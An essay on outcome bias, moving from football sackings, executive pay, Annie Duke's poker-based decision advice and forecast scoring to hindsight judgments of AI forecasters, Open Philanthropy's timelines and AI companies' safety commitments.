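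Clubs that replaced an underperforming manager then won between 0.24 and 0.42 more points per match, depending on the league. The new manager may not have caused the improvement, because an unlucky run usually ends whoever is in charge, a pattern statisticians call regression to the mean. By the end of the season, the clubs had recovered none of their earlier shortfall against bookmakers' predictions. This comparison is not conclusive, because bookmakers may have expected the new manager to help and raised their predictions.

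Boards may also knowingly sack managers for their own benefit. In Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Irrational managerial changes remain the norm in Europe's top football leagues*, van Ours points out that a board looks decisive if results improve after a sacking and can say it tried if they do not. The sacking may therefore be sensible for the board even if it is a poor decision for the team.

### Executives and investment agents

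Company boards also pay for luck. In *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2001) studied gains that a chief executive could not have caused, such as an oil company's extra profit when the world price of oil rises. Pay responded as much to a dollar of these gains as to a dollar of company performance in general. Better-governed companies paid less for luck, which Bertrand and Mullainathan took as a sign that some chief executives control their own pay. That could happen without anyone mistaking luck for skill. A board might also raise pay during an oil boom because rival companies are offering more.

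A laboratory experiment can rule out most of these explanations. At Tilburg University in the Netherlands, 67 students each had an agent who invested 100 points for them in each of five rounds. The risky investment had a one in three chance of returning three and a half times the stake, and otherwise lost all of it. The students could see exactly how much the agent had risked, so they learned nothing more about the decision from the result. Those who chose the agent's reward after seeing the result gave an average of 28.8 points after a win and 10.5 after a loss. Those who chose it beforehand gave about 19 in both cases.

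Winners may have wanted to share their extra money, but the researchers found the same bias in a second experiment, where the investments were hypothetical and there was nothing to share. In a third, owners first told their agents how much risk to take. They were more satisfied with agents who ignored the request and won than with agents who followed it and lost.

Luck can also have lasting effects on a career. The Conversation article reports that young Dutch researchers who only just qualified for a postdoctoral grant were 50% more likely to become professors than those who just missed out. The grant itself may have helped them, but it also made them look like better researchers.

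### Annie Duke's *Thinking in Bets*

In *Thinking in Bets* (2018), Duke applies the lessons of poker to other decisions. A player who bets everything on a pair of aces against a pair of kings, before any shared cards appear, will lose nearly one time in five. A player who concludes from such a loss that the bet was a mistake will play worse in future. Duke reports that when she asks executives for their best and worst decisions of the past year, they almost always name the ones with the best and worst results.

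Duke argues that most decisions resemble poker more than chess. A chess player can see all the pieces, and the game involves little luck. Someone who accepts a job or launches a product has incomplete information and cannot control everything that happens next. Like Edwards, Duke therefore sees the decision as a bet on one possible future, which means giving up whatever the alternatives would have brought.

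Duke's main example is the end of the 2015 Super Bowl, the championship game of American football. The Seattle Seahawks were four points behind the New England Patriots with 26 seconds left and one timeout to stop the clock. They were one yard from the goal line on second down, so they had up to three attempts to score a touchdown and take the lead. Most people expected them to give the ball to Marshawn Lynch, a powerful runner. Their coach, Pete Carroll, called a pass instead, and Malcolm Butler of the Patriots intercepted it. Many commentators called it the worst decision in Super Bowl history. Carroll called it "the worst result of a call ever", and Duke thinks he was right.

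An interception was very unlikely. Duke notes that no team had thrown one from the one-yard line that season and that the rate over the previous 15 seasons was about 2%. Passing also made sense because the clock stops after an incomplete pass but keeps running after a failed run. With one timeout, Seattle could count on only two attempts if it ran each time, but three if it passed once and ran twice.

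To illustrate how much a third attempt could be worth, suppose a run scores 55% of the time, and a pass scores 50% of the time, falls incomplete 48% of the time and is intercepted 2% of the time. These figures are invented but plausible. The table leaves out fumbles, and each sequence of plays ends when the team scores.

| Order of plays | Chance of a touchdown |
|---|---|
| Run, run | 80% |
| Pass, run, run | 88% |
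| Run, pass, run | 89% |
| Run, pass, run, if the defence expects the pass and it scores only 45% of the time | 88% |

Benjamin Morris defended Carroll on similar grounds at FiveThirtyEight, a statistical journalism website. He thought the Patriots' coach, Bill Belichick, had made the bigger mistake by letting the clock run down before the pass. A timeout would have left the Patriots time to reply to a touchdown.

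There is still a serious case against the call, because the clock is a reason to pass once but not necessarily to pass first. Seattle could have run, called its timeout, passed, and still had time for a last attempt. In the table, this order does slightly better than Carroll's because the team risks an interception only if the first run fails. Carroll's order has the advantage of surprise, since the Patriots would have expected a pass after a failed run and a timeout. On these figures, the two orders are about equal if losing the surprise lowers the pass's chance of scoring from 50% to 45%.

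The 2% figure is also an average for all passes from the one-yard line, and Seattle chose a quick throw into the crowded middle of the field, where a defender was more likely to reach the ball than on a throw towards the sideline. The Patriots had been poor at stopping short runs that season. A critic could have made all these points before the play, so they are not examples of resulting. The decision was probably close, which makes the commentators' verdict unreasonable but does not prove that Carroll was right.

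### Duke's methods, and whether they work

*Thinking in Bets* recommends stating beliefs as percentages and forming a small group whose members agree to challenge one another's reasoning. A person asking the group about a decision should describe the situation up to the choice and leave out the outcome. Duke also recommends the premortem, devised by the psychologist Gary Klein, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and lists the reasons.

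*How to Decide* (2020) turns these ideas into written exercises. Before choosing, the reader lists the possible outcomes, how good or bad each would be, and how likely each is. The reader also writes down what they know at the time, so they can later compare it with what they learned after deciding. A manager hiring a salesperson, for example, might write that there is a 70% chance the person will stay for two years and that the main risk is a long commute. If the salesperson leaves after six months because of the commute, the manager can ask whether they should have put the chance of leaving early higher than 30%. Without the record, the manager might remember the commute as an obvious warning, or forget having noticed it.

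*Quit* (2022) is about when to abandon a decision. Duke advises people to set "kill criteria" in advance, each with a condition and a date. A company might agree to drop a product if it has fewer than 500 paying customers by June. People who wait until June to decide what counts as failure will usually find a reason to continue, especially if they have already spent a lot of money.

Some of these methods have evidence behind them individually, but apparently no controlled trial has tested the whole programme. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth (1975) asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later to recall their predictions. People tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. This is a good reason to keep a written record, but it does not show that keeping one leads to better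 decisions. The Tilburg experiment supports judging a decision before learning its result, because the owners who did so could not reward luck.

Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) found that a premortem reduced students' confidence in a plan more than other methods of criticism did, but they did not show that it made plans succeed more often. On quitting, Duke cites an experiment by the economist Steven Levitt in which people undecided about a major change tossed a coin. Those whose toss came up in favor of the change were more likely to make it, and they reported being happier six months later. This suggests that undecided people often stay too long, but Levitt did not test kill criteria.

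One objection to Duke's approach is that anyone who keeps failing can claim that their process was good and blame bad luck. Written probabilities make this claim harder to sustain. Suppose a manager gives each of ten hires a 70% chance of working out, and only three do. If the estimates were right and the hires were independent, three or fewer successes would happen only about 1% of the time. The manager might still have an excuse, such as a recession that affected all ten, but can no longer convincingly blame separate bad luck in each case.

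A manager could avoid this test by writing down low probabilities, but would then have to explain why the hires were worth making. Kill criteria are more useful for a single long project, which provides no such series of results, because they commit people beforehand to what will count as failure.

### Julia Galef on bets worth taking

Julia Galef, a writer and co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning skills, gives similar advice in *The Scout Mindset* (2021). Duke mainly discusses how people judge a bet once it is over, while Galef's eighth chapter is about what they need to believe before they make one. Galef argues that it is enough to believe the bet has a positive expected value, even if it will probably fail. Popular advice, by contrast, tells people to convince themselves that they will succeed.

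Galef's examples are Elon Musk, who gave his rocket company SpaceX about a 10% chance of success, and Jeff Bezos, who gave Amazon about 30%. At 10%, a bet has a positive expected value only if the gain from success is more than nine times the loss from failure. At 30%, the gain must be more than about 2.3 times the loss. Musk also thought that a failed SpaceX might still advance space technology, so he considered failure a smaller loss.

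People who deceive themselves about the odds cannot make this calculation. Galef adds that estimating the odds realistically helps people choose between goals, decide how much to stake and notice when a plan needs to change. A founder who expects a 30% chance of success may still start the company but keep enough savings to live on if it fails. Keeping that reserve matters because few people make enough large bets for their luck to even out, and a bet with a high expected value can still ruin someone who stakes everything on it.

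Galef also advises people to come to terms with possible failure before they begin. Someone who has pictured failing and decided they could bear it can work hard without needing to believe they will succeed. If they do fail, they have less reason to blame themselves, because they already knew that a good bet could fail.

Musk's and Bezos's odds are well known because their companies succeeded. If 100 founders each correctly gave themselves a 10% chance, about 90 would fail, and few people would ask them what odds they had given. Concluding from SpaceX's success that Musk's estimate was accurate, or that the company was a good bet, would be resulting. The two cases do show that a person can put great effort into something they expect to fail, which is Galef's main point, but they cannot show whether realistic founders do better than overconfident ones. Finding that out would require a record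 of the odds that many founders gave at the start, including those who failed.

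## Can forecasters and AI companies be judged by how things turned out?

A forecast that states a probability is easier to judge than most decisions, because anyone can compare it with what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a true probability of 30%. A forecaster who says 30% scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not, an average of 0.21. One who says 90% scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not, an average of 0.57. The first forecaster is far better, but the second gets the better score whenever the event happens, which is 30% of the time.

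More questions leave less room for luck. If both forecasters repeat these forecasts for ten unrelated events, each with a 30% chance, the worse one comes out ahead only when at least seven of the ten happen, which has a probability of about 1%. Smaller differences in skill take many more questions to detect. A forecaster who says 40% instead of 30% scores only 0.01 worse on average, and the better forecaster would need more than 200 unrelated questions to lead 95% of the time. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which uses a different scoring scale, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots by 0.26 points per question. That lead is tiny compared with the variation between questions, so it is almost no evidence about which team is better. In three earlier tournaments, the professionals had led by 11 to 20 points, and those leads were statistically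 significant.

Questions about AI often depend on the same trend, so ten of them tell us less about a forecaster's skill than ten unrelated questions would. In the extreme case, where all ten events happen or none do, the worse forecaster wins 30% of the time, just as with a single question. When questions are partly related, n questions with an average correlation of r carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n - 1)r) unrelated ones. For example, ten questions with an average correlation of 0.5 carry about as much information as 1.8 unrelated ones.

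Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which the AI Digest asked 421 people to predict AI progress in 2025. The median forecast was almost exactly right on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath (40%, against an actual 40.7%) but too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills (62%, against 82%). Scores on the survey's five benchmarks are correlated, perhaps because they all reflect one general capability. People who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected this later, so the results are little help in judging which group is right about the long run.

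### Todd's scoring of AI forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself predicted faster progress than most, but some of his forecasts were still far too slow.

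| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
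| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

These failures probably have much the same cause. AI began improving faster in 2024 and kept doing so, and a forecaster who misjudged that one trend would have been too low on every row of the table. The table is therefore good evidence that superforecasters got one important thing wrong, but weaker evidence that they are generally bad at forecasting AI.

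Todd also looks for the errors behind the misses, and so judges the reasoning as well as the result. One error was not fully accounting for how benchmark scores rise. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a jump from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. Someone could have pointed that out in 2025 without knowing what would happen next. Todd also placed many forecasts halfway between the older, slower trend and the newer, faster one. Todd now calls this a mistake too, but it is less clear that it was. If both trends were about equally plausible in early 2025, splitting the difference was sensible, even though progress later followed the faster one.

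The same care applies to Todd's estimate that AI had a 7% chance of solving a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027. Todd writes that AI seems to have done so in September 2026, and calls the estimate "woefully off". The result favours a rival who had said 50% by about seven to one. That is strong evidence from one question, but events with a 7% chance do sometimes happen. A better reason to think the estimate was poor is that it relied on Todd's expectation of a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new mathematical ideas.

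The choice of forecasts also affects the verdict. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows 12 of the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By August 2026 it had settled five and marked four as wrong, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The list could make AI seem more overhyped than it was, because loud predictions tend to be extreme and a yes-or-no grade treats a prediction that comes true a year late as a complete failure. Todd allows for delay and finds that what company leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18.

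Even the same set of predictions can get different grades, depending on how the results are combined. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI automating its own development and becoming superintelligent. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They got that figure by grouping the predictions into categories. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%.

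### The dispute over Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has been one of the largest funders of AI safety research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, argued in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) that the foundation had let badly reasoned beliefs control its funding. He gave two examples. In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra compared the computing power needed to train a transformative AI with that of human brains and biological evolution, and estimated a median arrival date of about 2050. In another report, Joe Carlsmith put the risk of catastrophe at about 5%. Yudkowsky invited people with inside knowledge to prove him wrong.

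His complaint is mainly about reasoning. He published a long criticism of Cotra's method in 2021, before ChatGPT appeared, so it did not depend on later events. But he also appeals to those events when he describes the criticism as "clearly correct in retrospect" in the discussion under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* on the forum LessWrong. The speed of recent progress makes the 2050 date look too late, but it does not show that his objections were right.

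Some replies said the outcome was not yet known. The commenter titotal pointed out that neither human-level AI nor an AI catastrophe had happened yet. Matthew Barnett noted that Cotra's date was for AI that could raise world economic growth to 20–30% a year, and thought a median of about 2050 was still reasonable for that. Toby Ord answered Yudkowsky's claim about Oxford researchers with a record from 2017, when eight people at the university's Future of Humanity Institute drew their probabilities for when human-level AI would arrive. Their median dates ran from 2024 to 2079, with 2034 in the middle. Ord thinks these dates have held up well, although he too is judging them before human-level AI has arrived.

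Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw the foundation's AI work from 2016 to 2022, defended its decisions separately from its forecasts. Replying to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he wrote that in 2021 he had put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, and that he now puts it above 50%. But he thought even 10% was enough to justify urgent action. For example, a precaution that costs $1 million and would be worth $20 million if transformative AI arrived by 2036 is worth buying at either probability. He added that the people who expected transformative AI soonest often wanted more money for technical research and less for policy, which he thinks would have been worse.

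This reply is strong where the decision would have been the same at either probability. It is weaker where the probability mattered, such as in deciding how quickly to spend or how loudly to warn the public. Yudkowsky also objects that funders who told researchers the danger was probably distant got less useful research. Another reply cites a 2016 document in which Karnofsky wrote that a chance above 10% within 20 years was an important reason to prioritize AI. The document is better evidence than anyone's memory because it predates the recent progress in AI.

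Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defended both the method and the bet. He called Cotra's approach the worst way to predict AI timelines except for all the others, and wrote that the foundation "looks great in retrospect". He judged the method against the alternatives of the time, but his praise for the bet depends partly on how things turned out. In a retrospective on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026), Scott Alexander finds that most of the assumptions critics attacked have proved correct, but that the report's date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. This can happen when one or two numbers in a mostly sound model are wrong.

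### Trusting people who were right

People in these arguments sometimes explicitly accuse each other of outcome bias. In *All of Steven Byrnes's Comments + Replies*, Byrnes defended self-taught commentators, arguing that they had turned out to be right about face masks. Yarrow Bouchard answered, "This sounds like outcome bias to me". That objection is fair only if the commentators' reasons were poor at the time.

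In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews attended a conference of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and thought their worry about AI was a distraction. In 2026 he wrote that he had been badly wrong, that the people who staked their careers on AI had won their bet, and that he now trusts that community much more. He does not mention outcome bias. One successful bet is limited evidence of good judgment because, as with SpaceX, people remember the bold bets that succeeded and forget the rest.

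Matthews has better evidence than the single bet. He cites the accurate predictions for 2025 that Ajeya Cotra and the forecaster Peter Wildeford made at the end of 2024. Epoch AI reports that they came third and 14th among the 421 forecasters in the AI Digest survey. Matthews also examines his own reasoning in 2015, when he assumed that if AI were so important, governments, insurers and leading scientists would already be preparing for it. That was a poor assumption whatever happened later, because large institutions often fail to prepare for unusual events.

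Forecasters who were right about AI progress deserve some credit when they predict catastrophe, but not much. Predicting progress largely required seeing that more computing power would keep producing better models, while predicting catastrophe requires a view about whether people can control those models. Shah notes that there has been little evidence on this so far. Scoring forecasts will not settle the matter either, because if a forecast of human extinction were correct, nobody would be left to record it.

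### Hindsight verdicts on AI companies

Judging a company's strategy is harder than judging a surgeon's decision, because nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. In 2017, for example, Open Philanthropy awarded $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. It expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI later set up a for-profit arm, and in 2022 it released ChatGPT, which set off a race among technology companies.

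Yudkowsky has called OpenAI's launch a disaster for humanity's chances of survival, which would make any support for it look bad. But OpenAI would probably have grown without the grant, since its founders had already announced $1 billion in pledges. A fair critic would ask whether a board seat was likely to bring real influence, and whether the foundation's support would make OpenAI look safer than it was. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that learning the reasons for the grant would teach people little now. Another replied that identifying the thinking behind an old mistake can help people avoid repeating it.

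OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-2 is the opposite case, since the harm that people feared did not appear. In February 2019 the company published only a small version, saying that people might use the full model to produce fake news and spam. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hype and of obstructing research. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, reporting no strong evidence of misuse. Whether the nine-month delay was worthwhile depends on how likely serious misuse seemed in February 2019, though the caution is easy to mock now that GPT-2 looks harmless.

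People who agree that AI is dangerous disagree about the founding of Anthropic in 2021. Its founders had left OpenAI and wanted a company that put safety first. Matthews counts one of them, Chris Olah, among the people whose bet on AI succeeded. *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, a reply to Matthews, argues that people who feared AI ended up helping to build it. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had pushed OpenAI to train much larger models when some colleagues preferred a more gradual approach. He also helped develop a method of training models with human feedback, which was meant to make them safer and also made them far more useful as products.

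The reply admits that all this might have happened anyway. It is more persuasive in arguing that AI researchers could have chosen at the time to say less about how well larger models worked, just as the physicist Leo Szilard at first kept his work on nuclear chain reactions secret and urged colleagues to do the same. Neither Matthews nor the reply discusses outcome bias, but both judge choices made years ago partly by what followed. If advanced AI goes well, founding Anthropic will look wiser than it does now, even though the information its founders had in 2021 will not have changed.

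### Why a lack of disasters proves little

If each release of a new AI model carries an independent 5% risk of disaster, there is a 60% chance that ten releases will pass without a disaster. Someone who initially thinks a 5% risk and no risk are equally likely should be only 63% confident in no risk after ten safe releases. Rejecting a 5% risk at the usual 95% confidence level would take 59 safe releases. These calculations also assume that the releases are alike, but each new model can usually do things that earlier ones could not.

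People tend to find a run of safe results more reassuring than they should. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students and NASA staff to rate the manager of a space mission that ended in success, failure or a near miss, where only luck prevented failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much lower after a failure.

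In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley found that the danger felt smaller to these people, though they had not necessarily changed their estimates of the probability of failure.

AI companies could make the same error, though Dillon and Tinsley did not study them. Suppose a company discovers that a safeguard against helping with biological weapons was switched off for a week and that nobody took advantage of it. Managers might count the week as evidence that the model is safe. They would learn more by asking why nobody noticed the fault and what would have happened if a determined attacker had noticed it.

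### When results and broken promises should count

Outsiders still have good reason to judge AI companies partly by results. They see little of how a company reaches its decisions, so the inference defence applies, and the company has a motive to describe its reasoning favourably. Secrecy makes that reasoning even harder to judge. Another comment on Yudkowsky's post describes a private talk in 2018 whose hosts, people close to Open Philanthropy, took short AI timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, so outsiders could neither credit nor criticise their view. The hosts feared that stating it openly would draw others into AI without convincing them of the danger.

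Forecasters can overestimate AI companies' motive to hide bad news. Many in the AI Digest survey expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, because these would suggest that their models could help hackers. Companies reported them anyway, and Epoch AI thinks this is one reason the forecasts were too low.

A broken commitment is usually better evidence than a bad result, because keeping a promise depends much less on luck. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, after the team had broken up, that OpenAI never gave it that share. Counting this against the company is not outcome bias. Circumstances can justify changing a commitment, but the company should then explain what changed.

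Published thresholds give outsiders something to check before anything goes wrong. OpenAI's 2023 safety framework had four levels of risk, from low to critical, in each of four areas. A model reached the "high" level for biological and similar weapons if, for example, it gave someone with basic training enough help to create such a threat. People could debate whether that threshold was right before any model reached it, and then see how the company responded when one did. This works only if the thresholds stay in place. The AI Digest survey included a question about whether the risk from persuasion would rise from medium to high, but OpenAI removed that category in April 2025, so the question had no answer.

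Companies could also record forecasts before each release, such as the probability that someone will bypass the main safeguards within three months. Over many releases, outsiders could compare these forecasts with events, as they can with a manager's decision records, though they should count related forecasts as fewer tests than the same number of unrelated ones. If a forecast is too sensitive to publish, the company can publish a hash of it, a short code calculated from the document, as the comment about the 2018 talk suggests. Anyone who later sees the document can use the hash to check that nobody has altered it. A company could still cheat by publishing hashes of several contradictory forecasts and revealing only the one that came true, so it would need to commit to revealing all of them by a fixed date.
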